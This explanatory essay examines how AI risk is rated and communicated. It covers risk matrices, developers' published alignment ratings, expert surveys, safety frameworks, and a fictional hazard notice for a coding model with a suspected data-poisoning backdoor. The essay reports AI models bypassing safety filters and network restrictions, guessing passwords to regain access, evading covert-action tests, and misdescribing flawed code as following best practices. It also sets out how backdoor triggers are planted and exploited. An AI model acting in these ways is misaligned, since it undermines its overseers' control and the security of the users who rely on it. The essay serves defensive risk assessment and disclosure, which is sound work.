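The matrix ranks B above A, although A's average loss is four times as large. For both hazards, the probability (as a decimal) and the loss in millions of dollars add up to 0.75. Among hazards that fit this pattern, every one rated medium has a lower average loss than every one rated low. The matrix would therefore get every comparison between the two grades wrong, while a coin toss would get about half right.

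This pattern is plausible because people work hardest to prevent serious harm, which makes it rarer, as Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015) point out in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?* AI developers also put more effort into preventing help with weapons than into preventing rude replies. According to an extract quoted by Wolters Kluwer, Cox accepted that a matrix can be very useful when the likelihood and severity of harm rise together.

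Cox also objects that one grade can cover very different risks. Vatanpour and colleagues found this in their own matrix for infections spread by blood transfusion, where the "low" grade covered calculated risk values from 0.003 to 3, a thousandfold range.

Talbot (2018) defends risk matrices but grants that they have many limitations and can mislead when inexperienced or biased people use them. An experienced and honest user would still rank hazards A and B in the wrong order, because the error comes from the grid.

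Vatanpour and colleagues make a stronger case by testing Cox's argument on real data. Among 12 infections, the more severe ones were much rarer, as Cox's argument requires, but their matrix still ranked the infections broadly in order of calculated risk. Epstein-Barr virus, for example, had a medium grade and a calculated risk of 90, while TT virus had a low grade and a risk of 3. The kind of error Cox described appeared only after they added made-up hazards based on the trend in their data. They conclude that matrices should inform decisions but not drive them, and that abandoning matrices altogether would go too far.

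Their result depends partly on the matrix's logarithmic scales, on which each step multiplies likelihood or size by the same amount. Suppose every step is tenfold and the grade is the total number of steps up the two scales. A hazard can still get a higher grade than one with a greater average loss, but only if the two are one grade apart and their average losses differ by less than a factor of ten. The two-by-two matrix has no such limit on how far apart misordered hazards can be, because its lower categories extend to zero.

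Better scales don't help if the rater can't place the hazard on them. The chance that a backdoor in the coding model will cause harm this year could, for example, be anywhere from 0.01% to 10%. That range covers three tenfold steps, and the model could deserve any of three grades even if the size of the harm were known exactly. The rater could mark all three cells, much as an avalanche forecaster draws a taller rectangle when the likelihood is uncertain.

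## Risk levels published by AI developers and expert panels

AI developers publish risk levels for whole models, whereas vulnerability scores rate individual flaws. In August 2026 Anthropic raised its rating of the risk that its models will act against human intentions and help cause a catastrophe, from "very low" to "low". A few weeks later OpenAI placed GPT-6 Astra at the top level of its scale for hacking ability. Neither rating is the probability that a product will harm its buyer.

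### How Anthropic arrived at "very low"

Anthropic publishes a system card, a long document of test results, with each new model, and occasional risk reports that cover all its models together. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, dated 24 July, gives the overall alignment risk as "very low". Alignment risk here means the risk of seriously harmful outcomes that a model makes possible through misaligned actions. Anthropic has in mind a model that people rely on heavily and that can access sensitive systems, act on its own and conceal what it does. Such a model might irreversibly raise the odds of a global catastrophe.

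The clinic's unsafe database query would do far less harm than that, so a coding model could contain the flaw and still deserve a "very low" rating. Backdoors may also fall outside the rating because Anthropic, in its report on an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, excluded threats in which people's intentional harmful actions play a central role, as they do in most backdoor attacks.

Anthropic rated Opus 5 mainly by comparing it with Claude Fable 5, its most capable generally available model, whose risk it had already rated "very low". It judged that Opus 5 was no more capable overall and that its tendencies were no more worrying, so it kept the same rating. The Fable 5 rating in turn built on one for Claude Mythos Preview. Building on earlier ratings saves work, but an error in the first assessment carries over to every later model. Comparing capabilities also helps little with hidden triggers,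 because equally capable models can have learned from different data.

New evidence also came from training, where the most notable problem was that Opus 5 sometimes stated an answer confidently when it was unsure. In two sets of tests for covert action, SHADE-Arena and LinuxArena, it went undetected more often than some recent models but less often than Mythos Preview. It scored better than Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 on most measures of alignment. When Anthropic's staff used Opus 5, monitoring caught occasional attempts by the model to bypass safety filters or network restrictions. An intermediate version that was accidentally logged out of a service tried to get back in by guessing common passwords.

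Anthropic says such incidents occur in fewer than 0.01% of the model's monitored responses. This is the closest the assessment comes to giving a likelihood, and its reference class is clear. A rate just below that limit would still mean almost 100 incidents per million responses. Anthropic doesn't consider them a significant risk because the model was trying to finish the user's task and had no separate aim of its own.

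In its assessment of Opus 5, Anthropic rates the overall risk as "very low" without giving a probability or time period. It adds only that the risk is higher than for models released before Mythos Preview.

That assessment doesn't mention backdoors either. On hidden objectives, Anthropic reports that it found no deliberate underperformance on tests, overtly malicious actions or long-term strategic deception in its monitoring. This is useful evidence about whether the model schemes in everyday use, but a model with a dormant trigger would produce the same results. Anthropic also acknowledges that Opus 5 was often aware of being tested, though less so than some other recent models. To make the tests harder to recognise, it ran audits in real computing environments on its own code. This helps if the model behaves differently when it recognises a test, but not if the trigger is a phrase the audits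 never include.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) comes closer to addressing latent failure modes. One of its headings pairs "no dangerous coherent misaligned goals" with "limited context-dependent misalignment". Dubiński and colleagues' models, which turned hostile when a conversation involved the sea, were misaligned in the second way. Neither these models nor a coding model that writes unsafe queries needs a coherent goal to cause harm, so much of the danger from latent failures remains even if dangerous goals are ruled out.

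### How "very low" became "low"

Anthropic first tried out these ratings on the models it had in use in summer 2025. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) published their conclusion in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, together with an internal review and an independent review by METR, which evaluates AI models. Later ratings are below.

| Models rated | Anthropic's rating of misalignment risk |
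|---|---|
| Models in use in summer 2025 | Very low, but not fully negligible |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Very low but not negligible |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for previous models |
| Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) | Very low, but higher than before Mythos Preview |
| All models (August 2026) | Low |
| Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) | Low |

The scale is too coarse to show small changes in risk. Anthropic thought the risk had risen with Mythos Preview, but not by enough to change the grade, so it had to describe the increase in an added clause that a hurried reader would skip. It also warned then that it would need to speed up its work on protections to keep risks low.

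Anthropic says in the system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 that it changed the risk level to "low" because recent disclosures about how models behaved in cybersecurity tests had increased its uncertainty. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) also reports that recent cybersecurity incidents prompted the change.

Greater uncertainty can be a good reason to raise a likelihood. Suppose a rater is sure that the chance of a disaster is 0.01%. After new incidents, they think there is a 10% chance that they have misunderstood the models, in which case the chance of a disaster would be 1%. Their overall estimate rises to about 0.11%, eleven times the original, although they still think the original figure is probably right. But a reader who sees only a "low" rating can't tell whether the models have become more dangerous or the rater has become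 less sure. The IPCC's separate scales for likelihood and confidence would show which had changed.

Readers can check very little when a risk level is given as a single word. The summary of the system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 originally gave alignment risk as "low". On 25 June Anthropic (2026) changed this to "very low" to match the detailed assessment further down. A probability beside the word "low" might have alerted readers to the mistake, if the two had disagreed. In August the same one-word difference dominated news coverage of Anthropic's new risk report.

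The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* argues that coverage of the report missed a more serious disclosure in it. From May 2025 to April 2026, filters meant to stop the models from helping with biological weapons didn't run on contractors' chats. In the Opus 5 card, Anthropic rates the risk from known chemical and biological weapons as low but not negligible, and this rating relies partly on such filters. Its reliability therefore depends partly on the evidence that the filters are running.

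Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who reviews these documents at length, objects in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's report covers events only up to 15 July, a month before it appeared. In *Claude Opus 4.8* he also argues that the absence of a disaster is weak evidence about current risk, because models are becoming capable faster than alignment techniques are improving. The evidence on dormancy fits his view that the absence of a disaster is weak evidence. His claim about the pace of capabilities and alignment is his own judgement, and neither he nor Anthropic quantifies the rise in risk.

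### OpenAI's "Critical"

OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra on what the model can do. In August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra would reach "Critical" cyber capability. In September, it said Astra was its first model at that level.

The August wording, "cannot rule out", described a gap in the evidence. It would be true whether the chance of the higher grade was 2% or 90%, so readers couldn't tell how likely OpenAI thought that grade was. The September wording settled the grade, but it didn't give the chance that anyone would use Astra for a damaging attack, which also depends on who has access, which requests the safeguards block and what attackers want. Tightening access, for example, would lower the risk without changing Astra's capability.

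Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) write in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* that, across the field, publicly available estimates of AI risk mostly measure capabilities, which should be inputs to a risk model. The output should be a likelihood and an amount of harm. Readers from computer security may also misread the word "critical", which they know as the top severity band for a software flaw.

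Capability grades are even less informative about hidden triggers. Souly and colleagues planted a working trigger in a model with 600 million parameters, which would rank near the bottom of any scale of hacking ability. A weak model with a backdoor could harm the clinic even where a powerful model without one might not.

### What 272 experts expected

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports a survey of experts on 24 kinds of AI risk. Saeri, Graham and colleagues ran the survey in late 2025 and published it in June 2026. They used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, read one another's ratings and reasons, and can then revise their answers. Over three rounds, the experts estimated the probability that each risk would cause harm of different sizes over the following five years, first if organisations carried on as usual and then if they adopted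 practical protections.

The five severity levels had anchors, or descriptions of the harm each level stood for. "Substantial" meant 1 to 99 casualties or losses of $1 million to $100 million. "Severe" went up to a million deaths or $10 billion in losses, and "catastrophic" meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. In the researchers' summary of the scale, a loss of $50 billion falls between the top two levels. They acknowledge that anchors at the same level may not be equally severe. For instance, a permanent authoritarian regime counts as catastrophic but might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million.

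The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm within five years if organisations carried on as usual. With protections in place, five risks stayed above 10%, including AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks, and all 24 stayed above 5%. Dangerous capabilities ranked highest, with a 21.5% chance of catastrophe under business as usual. Competitive pressure between developers had the same average severity, 3.49 out of 5, but a lower chance of catastrophe, 16.6%. Average severity alone would not show this difference, although the margins of error overlap.

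These margins, such as 16.9% to 26.4% for dangerous capabilities, describe uncertainty about the panel's average opinion. If every expert shared the same mistaken belief, the margin would be narrow and the estimate would still be wrong. The researchers say the figures summarise beliefs and are not calibrated against real events.

The percentages can't be combined without knowing how much the risks overlap. If 18 risks were independent and each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 85%. But a cyberattack by a rogue model might count under several headings at once. If the risks overlapped completely, the chance of any catastrophe could be as low as 21.5%, the highest estimate for any single risk. Touzet and colleagues complain that published attempts to quantify AI risk tend to neglect such dependencies.

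The survey's 21.5% chance of catastrophe and Anthropic's "very low" rating cover different risks. The survey covered AI of every kind, including deliberate misuse, while Anthropic rated the risk from misaligned actions by its own models. Neither estimate would help the clinic choose between two coding models. The survey's findings on responsibility are more relevant to the clinic. The experts judged AI users and the general public to be the most vulnerable, but assigned most of the responsibility for reducing the risks to developers, governments and other governance bodies. A hidden trigger creates the same mismatch, because the developer holds the training data and the clinic would suffer the damage.

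### Grades for the developers' own rules

Developers also publish frameworks that describe how they will identify and control severe risks. In December 2025 researchers at SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation, graded 12 of these in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. They used 65 weighted criteria taken from practice in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. Anthropic came first with 34% and Cohere last with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that followed the best practice among the 12 on each criterion would have scored 54%.

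All 12 scored below 25% on defining a risk tolerance, which is the greatest risk a company will accept, stated as a probability and a severity. Their thresholds often relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. Most also scored close to zero on commitments to look for risks they didn't already know about, which is the kind of search that backdoors with unknown triggers require.

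Under the SaferAI standard, a company would translate its risk tolerance into pairs of measurable thresholds. When an indicator of danger reaches its threshold, an indicator of protection must reach its own, or the company pauses. For example, a developer worried about poisoned data might track the share of its training files whose origin it can't establish. If that share passed 5%, the developer would have to check every database query written by the model before the query reached a customer. An outsider could verify whether the developer had followed this rule, but would find it hard to verify a promise to keep risk "acceptable".

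Vagueness could also have legal consequences. California's SB-53 requires large developers to publish a framework and allows fines of up to $1 million each time they violate it, but the SaferAI researchers say it remains unclear what counts as a violation. They also found that some companies had weakened their commitments over time without clearly explaining why.

The scores measure companies' written commitments, and a developer could do more or less than it promises. The researchers acknowledge that they checked whether commitments existed without judging their quality. They also chose the standard, a risk-management framework that Siméon Campos helped to write, and several of the graders co-wrote Touzet's case for risk modelling. Someone who doubts that AI risks can be quantified would have chosen other criteria, and the companies would probably have scored higher on them. The findings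 on independent oversight depend less on that choice, because a company needs internal auditors whether it expresses risk in numbers or in words. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero for involving internal auditors.

### The case for scenarios with numbers

Advocates of numerical estimates, such as Touzet and colleagues, ask for scenarios that trace each step from a hazard to the harm, with a likelihood and a severity for each, rather than just a percentage next to a label. Nuclear engineers use this approach, called probabilistic risk assessment, to find the sequences of failures that could damage a reactor core.

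The best argument for stating a numerical risk limit is that everyone who releases a model has already decided how much risk to accept. If the developer doesn't state the limit, outsiders have to guess it from the developer's protections, and they can't see when it changes. Stating a probability also makes the reasoning easier to correct than a phrase like "very low" does, because an expert who disagrees with "1 in 1,000" can ask which step in the scenario is wrong.

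In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) accept that nobody has the data for exact figures. They recommend that assessors choose from broad bands, such as one for each power of ten, and record the evidence and assumptions behind each choice. A workbook then combines the estimates into a report card for the model.

The clinic's coding model illustrates the uses and limits of the bands. The clinic would lose patient data within a year only if four things happened. The bands in this example are invented.

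| Step | Chance if the earlier steps happen |
|---|---|
| The model contains the failure mode | 0.1% to 10% |
| It writes an unsafe query for the clinic | 10% to 100% |
| The reviewer misses the query | 10% to 100% |
| An outsider finds and uses the hole | 1% to 10% |

Multiplying the low ends of the ranges for the four steps gives a chance of 1 in 10 million, and multiplying the high ends gives 1 in 100. The true value is more likely to lie in between, since all four steps are unlikely to be at the same extreme, but a manager could hardly set a budget from such a wide range.

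The scenario is more useful for comparing precautions. If a second reviewer catches nine out of ten of the queries that the first one misses, the chance of a loss falls tenfold, whatever the value of *h*. The clinic would still need a rough idea of *h* to decide whether the second reviewer is worth the salary.

### The case against, and what to use instead

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2024 that estimates of the chance of human extinction from AI are too unreliable to inform policy. A forecaster can extrapolate from similar past events or work from a theory of how the event would happen. Extinction by AI has no past cases, and nobody has a tested theory of it, so forecasters can rely only on personal judgement. Expressing that judgement as a number makes it look like a measurement, and governments may act on it as if it were one.

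Engineers can estimate how often a power grid will fail by combining the known failure rates of its generators, lines and transformers. Wisakanto and colleagues concede that a language model doesn't divide into parts with known failure rates, and that its behaviour can change with further training or in a new setting. They therefore use wider bands and state their assumptions, which makes the uncertainty clear but doesn't supply the missing data.

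Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is weaker once someone has found a trigger, because testers can then measure *a*, and refusing to publish the number would withhold useful evidence. The objection applies much more strongly to the chance that a model contains an undiscovered backdoor, which has no base rate.

One alternative is a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Clymer, Buhl and others have adapted the method to advanced AI since 2024. The argument may be that the model isn't capable of causing a given harm, that protections would prevent it, or that the model is unlikely to attempt it.

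For the clinic, the first argument fails because any competent coding model can write an unsafe query. To argue that this model won't write one, the clinic would have to rule out a hidden trigger, and neither scans nor clean tests can do that against a careful attacker. The argument from protections is more promising. If the clinic's database software rejects every query that doesn't check its input, the unsafe query does no harm, whatever the trigger is. The clinic can test whether the software does this without knowing anything about the model's training.

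The best argument for safety cases is that they can shift attention from a claim nobody can check to one that somebody can. Touzet and colleagues reply that a safety case isn't meant to cover every route to harm or to estimate how likely each is. For example, the database rule would not stop a model from leaking patient records in its answers, and a clinic that had thought only about queries might miss this. Touzet and colleagues want risk models to feed into safety cases, which would make the list of scenarios more complete.

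Required conditions are simpler still. A developer decides in advance that a model with certain capabilities must have certain protections, and applies them even if it can't establish exactly how dangerous the model is. Anthropic says it is hard to be fully confident whether Opus 5 can significantly help people with basic training to make known biological weapons, so it treated the model as if it could and applied the matching protections. The company argues that once those are in place, it matters less whether the model has crossed the threshold. This approach fails if the protections aren't running, and the disclosure about contractors' chats showed that the filters had been off.

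Touzet and colleagues compared nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations, and found that all five set fixed requirements for unacceptable events and use probabilities for the rest. They doubt that AI can yet meet strong fixed requirements, because nobody can prove how a model trained on data will behave. For a suspected backdoor, though, the requirement can apply to the product around the model. For example, a clinic could be required to check daily that its test environment is still disconnected from patient records.

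## A worked hazard notice for a model with a suspected hidden trigger

The hazard notice below is an illustration, not an existing standard. The model, its developer and the figures are all fictional.

A company releases Alder 2, a coding model whose weights anyone can download. Seven months later, auditors find 400 poisoned files in the public code collection that the company used to train it. One account uploaded all of them, and each contains a database query built from unchecked input. The files share several odd features, and some combination could be the trigger. The auditors try the features one at a time in test prompts, but Alder 2 writes safe queries every time. They don't know what the trigger is or whether the model has learned one.

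### The notice

| Layer | Entry |
|---|---|
| Source and date | The developer and the outside auditors, 3 March |
| Next update | 30 April, when the auditors expect to finish checking the rest of the training data |
| Summary | Alder 2 may have a backdoor that makes it write database code that outsiders can break into. Nobody has confirmed the backdoor or reported any harm from it. Check every database query that Alder 2 writes before using it. |
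| Type | Suspected backdoor with an unknown trigger. The payload is probably an unsafe database query, but there could be others. |
| Affected versions | Alder 2.0 and 2.1, including downloaded copies. Also any product whose makers trained these versions further or trained another model on their answers. Alder 1 is older than the poisoned files. |
| Affected uses | Most serious for agents that read text from strangers and publish code without review. Least serious for practice code that never touches real data. |
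| Likelihood that the backdoor exists | Of 100 models trained on files like these, about 10 to 50 would have a backdoor. |
| Accidental triggering, if the backdoor exists | Between 0.1 and 10 requests a day worldwide, out of about 100 million. For an average customer with 20,000 requests a month, a chance of 0.002% to 0.2% a month. |
| Deliberate triggering, if the backdoor exists | Not estimated, which does not mean low. Anyone who knows the trigger can use it whenever they can get text into Alder 2's input. |
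| Size | One unsafe query could expose every record in a customer's database. An attacker could use the same trigger against many customers. |
| Persistence | Unknown. Assume that neither time nor ordinary further training has removed the backdoor. |
| Confidence | High that somebody poisoned the training data. Low in both likelihood ranges. |
| Advice for programmers | Have a colleague or a separate tool check database queries. Do not rely on Alder 2 to check its own code. |
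| Advice for companies | Set database software to reject queries that do not check their input. Keep Alder 2 away from live records and from text that strangers can write. Ask suppliers whether their products contain it. |
| Reasons to raise the rating | Someone reproduces the payload, investigators trace a break-in to code from Alder 2, or the trigger becomes public. |
| Reasons to lower the rating | Training records show that the model saw only a few of the files, or testers find the trigger and it rarely works. |
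| Reason to withdraw the rating | Training records show that the model saw none of the files. |

The estimate of 10 to 50 models in 100 is a judgement. Souly and colleagues used 250 documents to plant a trigger that makes a model output gibberish, so 400 files could be enough, but nobody knows whether a trigger for unsafe code takes more. The auditors' tests found no trigger, which is a reason to lower the estimate a little, and a clean scan would be another.

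An attempted repair, like ordinary further training, would not be enough to lower the rating while the trigger is unknown. In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Huang and colleagues tried to remove backdoors from AI agents without knowing the triggers. Vaughan (2026) describes the work and calls its results encouraging but incomplete. The developer could train a replacement from scratch without the poisoned files, but the notice would still apply to every copy of versions 2.0 and 2.1.

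The advice against letting Alder 2 check its own code is based on a real test by CrowdStrike, in which DeepSeek-R1 wrote payment code with severe flaws and said it followed "PayPal's best practices".

Research on disaster warnings supports including most of these layers. *Tornado Warning Guidance and Graphics*, by Sutton, Fischer and Wood, cites a 1990 review that found that people are more likely to protect themselves if a warning covers the hazard, what to do, the location, the time and the source. For an AI model, the affected versions and uses take the place of a location. The Alder notice can't give a time for the danger, only the date of its next update.

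### How often the trigger would appear by accident

An ordinary request can contain the trigger by accident. If Alder 2 receives 100 million requests a day and one in a billion contains the trigger, this happens on average once every ten days. If one in ten million contains it, this happens ten times a day.

Over 30 days, these rates give 3 and 300 requests with the trigger. Even at the lower rate, the chance of at least one is about 95%. If the model always responds to the trigger, the overall chance of an unsafe query within a month is therefore close to the chance that the backdoor exists, which is 10% to 50%.

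The two trigger rates differ by a factor of 100 because the auditors don't know which combination of odd features would activate the trigger. They can only estimate the rate from how often similar combinations occur in ordinary code. The total number of requests is also uncertain, since nobody can count the requests people make to copies of the model on their own computers.

An average can also hide which users are in danger. AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* demonstrates models that repair faulty code correctly but add a harmless extra line when the code belongs to Linux, a widely used operating system. The models recognise Linux code from its file paths and style, so there is no secret word to search for. A Linux programmer could trigger this backdoor with nearly every request, while almost everyone else would never see it.

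If Alder 2's trigger were of this kind, all ten daily requests could come from one hospital's software team. The notice's figure of 0.2% a month would then be far too low for that team and too high for everyone else. CrowdStrike advises companies to test a coding assistant thoroughly in the environment where they will use it, because general benchmarks are not enough. Following that advice, the hospital team would test Alder 2 on its own code, which might contain the trigger without anyone knowing.

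Most accidental failures would probably do little harm. An unsafe query might end up in a student's exercise or a program that nobody finishes, and if it reached a public website, an outsider would still have to find it.

### What an attacker could do

Past traffic is a poor guide to the likelihood of deliberate triggering, because an attacker can send the trigger at any time. That likelihood depends on the attacker's access and motive.

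Access means being able to put text where Alder 2 will read it. An attacker would find this hard if a student ran the model offline on her own files, somewhat easier at a clinic where staff paste in outside documents, and easiest with an agent that reads bug reports from the public. All three could be using the same version of Alder 2, so a single likelihood of attack would not fit them all.

Motive depends on what the attacker could gain or lose from an attack. A clinic's patient records might be worth stealing, but the student's exercises would not be. Using the backdoor risks revealing it, so an attacker might save it for a valuable target. That would help protect less valuable targets, but not if the trigger became public, because many more people could then use it.

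A low accidental rate is no evidence that an attack is unlikely. A careful attacker would choose a trigger that seldom occurs by chance, since accidental failures could lead someone to discover the backdoor. The rate of 0.1 a day might therefore be low because an attacker chose the trigger to avoid discovery.

Merging the accidental and deliberate cases into one figure would mislead readers. Suppose the backdoor exists and its trigger appears by accident about once every ten days, producing about 37 unsafe queries a year. A rater also guesses that each year has a 5% chance of an attack that produces 1,000 unsafe queries, which adds an average of 50 a year. The merged figure is about 87 a year, or roughly one every four days, but a year without an attack would have about 37 and a year with one would have about 1,037.

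The expected total is an average of two very different kinds of year. In 19 years out of 20, about 37 unsafe queries would be scattered among unrelated users. In the other year, there would be more than 1,000, many in places the attacker had chosen. The expected total also depends heavily on the guess about how likely an attack is. If the chance were 0.5% instead of 5%, the total would be about 42, and if it were 20%, about 237.

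A company also needs to know which of the two dangers a precaution would reduce. Keeping strangers' text out of Alder 2's input would prevent many attacks but would do little about accidents, because the company's own programmers could still include the trigger unknowingly. Having someone check every query would reduce both dangers. The company could not compare these precautions using the merged figure.

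### The same warning as one danger level

Reduced to a single danger level, the notice would read "Alder 2: high danger".

A programmer who saw only this would not know which work to check. She might stop using Alder 2 even for harmless tasks, or keep using it for everything because she did not know what else to do. An experiment by Sutton and colleagues suggests that leaving out the advice would make the notice much less useful. The researchers showed each of 273 students one of four versions of a tornado warning for Lexington, Kentucky. One was the US weather service's standard social media post, and the others added instructions to the text, the picture or both.

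The instructions most affected whether students felt able to protect themselves. On a five-point scale, agreement that they knew what to do and could do it averaged 3.10 with the standard post and 4.05–4.28 with instructions. Agreement that these actions would keep them safe rose from 3.09 to 3.95–4.18. Understanding improved less, from 3.84 to 4.19.

Instructions did not significantly affect whether students believed the warning or wanted more information before acting. The experiment measured only what students said after reading a warning, not whether they would take shelter in a real storm. Most of the students had experience with tornado warnings, whereas a programmer may never have heard of a backdoor in a language model, and so may need instructions more.

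If the notice gave only a single level, a company that deploys the model wouldn't learn which versions and uses are affected. If it sold a product that another firm had built from Alder 2.1 under a different name, it might not realise that the warning applied. It also wouldn't learn whether the problem persists through further training, so it could mistakenly assume that its own training had solved it. And because it would know neither the likelihood nor the possible damage, it couldn't judge whether to replace the model or just add a reviewer.

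If the notice gave only a danger level, a regulator couldn't see the evidence behind it. "High" could mean that investigators had confirmed an attack, or that auditors had found 400 suspicious files and nothing else. If the developer later lowered the level to "moderate", the regulator couldn't check whether any of the stated reasons for lowering it applied.

In the European Union, the regulator might also have little other documentation. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, companies that sign the code for general-purpose AI commit to keeping detailed records on their models. The commitment does not cover free, open-source models without systemic risk, and Alder 2 could be one of these.

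A danger level would still be useful for sorting notices. A hospital with 50 AI products needs to know which to read first, and a level shown above the summary could help if developers agreed on what the levels meant.

### Who should be told, and when

Most disclosure rules were written for software that its maker can patch. In coordinated disclosure, whoever finds a flaw tells the maker privately and allows time for a fix before telling the public. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) shortens the deadline from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for others, starting with flaws Anthropic reports in January 2027. Anthropic explains that when one AI model finds a flaw, another is increasingly likely to find it too. Google's Project Zero, which also hunts for software flaws, will move to 30 days in January 2028, according to Infosecurity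 Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs*.

These deadlines cover flaws that AI finds in software, not flaws inside AI models. The same is true of Gold Eagle, a US government clearinghouse that Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* describes. Waiting 30 days makes sense when a patch is coming and attackers don't yet know about the flaw, but Alder 2's developer has no patch, and whoever planted the backdoor already knows about it.

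Some newer policies do cover flaws in models. Transluce, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, separates security vulnerabilities from behavioural flaws in its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*. It generally tells the developer about a vulnerability first and publishes within 60 days. A flaw counts as a vulnerability only if it is reproducible and has a feasible technical fix, and Alder 2's suspected backdoor meets neither condition. Transluce would probably treat the backdoor as a behavioural flaw and handle it case by case, partly by considering whether publicity would help people choose safer products without helping attackers much.

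In its *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, Mindgard says it will consider giving a company more time if only retraining can fix the flaw, provided that the company protects users in the meantime, for example with filters. The Alder developer could reasonably ask for more time to train a replacement, but that is no reason to delay advice that users can follow without it.

OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, published in September 2026, sets out how the company will disclose unexpected behaviour by its models. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* reports that OpenAI aims to publish straightforward cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within 12. The company has no fixed timetable for complex cases, which would probably include a suspected backdoor with an unknown trigger. The Indian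 Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* quotes OpenAI as saying the industry has no shared framework with explicit disclosure standards.

A clinic whose security team checks only the CVE list could also miss the Alder notice, because the notice might never appear there. NVIDIA argues that CVE numbers should generally go to applications and not to AI models, and it would track poisoned data and tampered weights through separate supply-chain systems.

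*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents. Developers said they need to know a model's version and how the user reached it, such as through a website or another company's product, but most of the systems' forms identify the model only by name. The researchers built a form that can send one report to several developers and databases. They leave flaws that spread through further training or shared training data to future work, and Alder 2's suspected backdoor could spread in both ways.

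Other developers may have used the same poisoned collection. Longpre and Appel (2025), in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, warn that researchers who find a flaw often tell only one developer, and propose a central body to pass on reports. Until such a body exists, the Alder auditors would have to contact the collection's maintainers and the other developers themselves.

The auditors would also have to say they are reporting a hazard. Longpre and colleagues define an incident as a real-world event that has caused harm, a loss or a breach of policy, and a hazard as conditions that may lead to an incident. OECD's *DeepSeek AI Generates Flawed Code for Disfavored Groups* (2025) classifies CrowdStrike's findings as an incident, although they came from an experiment and the entry describes the full consequences as speculative. Such entries would mislead anyone who counted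 incidents to estimate how often hidden failures cause harm.

### Four objections

#### False precision

The range of 10 to 50 models in 100 is open to Narayanan and Kapoor's objection that a number makes a judgement look like a measurement. The notice partly addresses this by using a wide range, stating low confidence and giving no estimate for deliberate triggering. But without the range, readers would have to make their own guess at what "may have a backdoor" meant.

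There is some evidence that probabilities help people decide. LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, asked participants to decide whether to salt a town's roads before a cold night. They followed the advice more often and made better decisions when the forecast included a probability. But participants made many decisions in a row, while a reader of the Alder notice makes one and may never learn whether it was right. Weather forecasters can also check their probabilities against thousands of past nights.

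The range is therefore safer to use for some decisions than for others. Checking database queries makes sense at either end, but replacing Alder 2 might be worth the cost only at the upper end, so a company should look for better evidence before replacing the model.

#### Help to attackers

The person who planted the backdoor would learn little from the notice except that someone had found the files, which might prompt them to attack early. Other criminals would learn that a trigger may exist and could search the public collection for it. The notice therefore leaves out the account name and the files' odd features. The auditors can send these details privately to other developers and companies that host the model.

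Transluce's policy allows this kind of selective disclosure. Transluce may withhold details that would mainly help attackers, especially for open-weight models that nobody can patch, and may give developers more detail than the public. Longpre and colleagues warn that a central collection of flaw reports would itself be a target for attackers.

Zorz (2026) reports in *AI-found bugs are expected to rise, and OpenAI has a five-stage response* that OpenAI's plan for software flaws found by AI lets a project's maintainers decide who learns first. Alder 2's developer can't rely on private warnings alone, because anyone can download the model and the developer has no full list of the people running copies. It can reach many of them only through a public notice.

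The decision would be harder if the auditors found the trigger. Publishing it would let every company test for the backdoor and block the trigger, but would also let anyone attack companies that hadn't blocked it yet. The auditors could tell hosting companies first and publish the trigger after a short delay, or sooner if attacks began. Anthropic makes a similar exception for software flaws, with a seven-day deadline when attackers are already using one.

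#### Warning fatigue

If the Alder estimate is right, 50% to 90% of notices like this one would concern models without a backdoor, and readers might start to ignore the notices. Tornado warnings in the United States have a comparable false alarm rate of about 75%, according to *Cry Wolf Effect?* (2019).

The evidence on whether false alarms make people complacent is mixed. The UCL Warning Research Centre (2023) concludes in a briefing that warnings become less effective over time when a hazard has many false alarms. But *Cry Wolf Effect?*, which surveyed 4,162 people in the southeastern United States, found that a county's actual share of false alarms did not predict whether people took protective action. Residents thought the warnings were more accurate than they were. In LeClerc and Joslyn's experiment, very high and very low false-alarm rates both led to worse decisions, while lowering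 the rate slightly made no significant difference.

The form of the warning may matter too. In *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?*, participants played a game in which they could pay to avoid a possible loss. Simply recommending an unusual precaution was less effective than giving probabilities, because the recommendation's false certainty made it more vulnerable to the cry-wolf effect. Giving both captured most of the benefits of each. Explaining how the probabilities led to the recommendation did not adequately replace stating the probabilities themselves. This is a reason to keep both the likelihood and the advice in the Alder notice.

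If a year passes without an incident, readers of the Alder notice could also take that as proof of a false alarm. The developer should therefore explain why it changes or withdraws a notice, which the UCL centre suggests can protect trust. Raters could limit the number of notices by requiring each one to have specific evidence, such as poisoned files, and at least one useful precaution.

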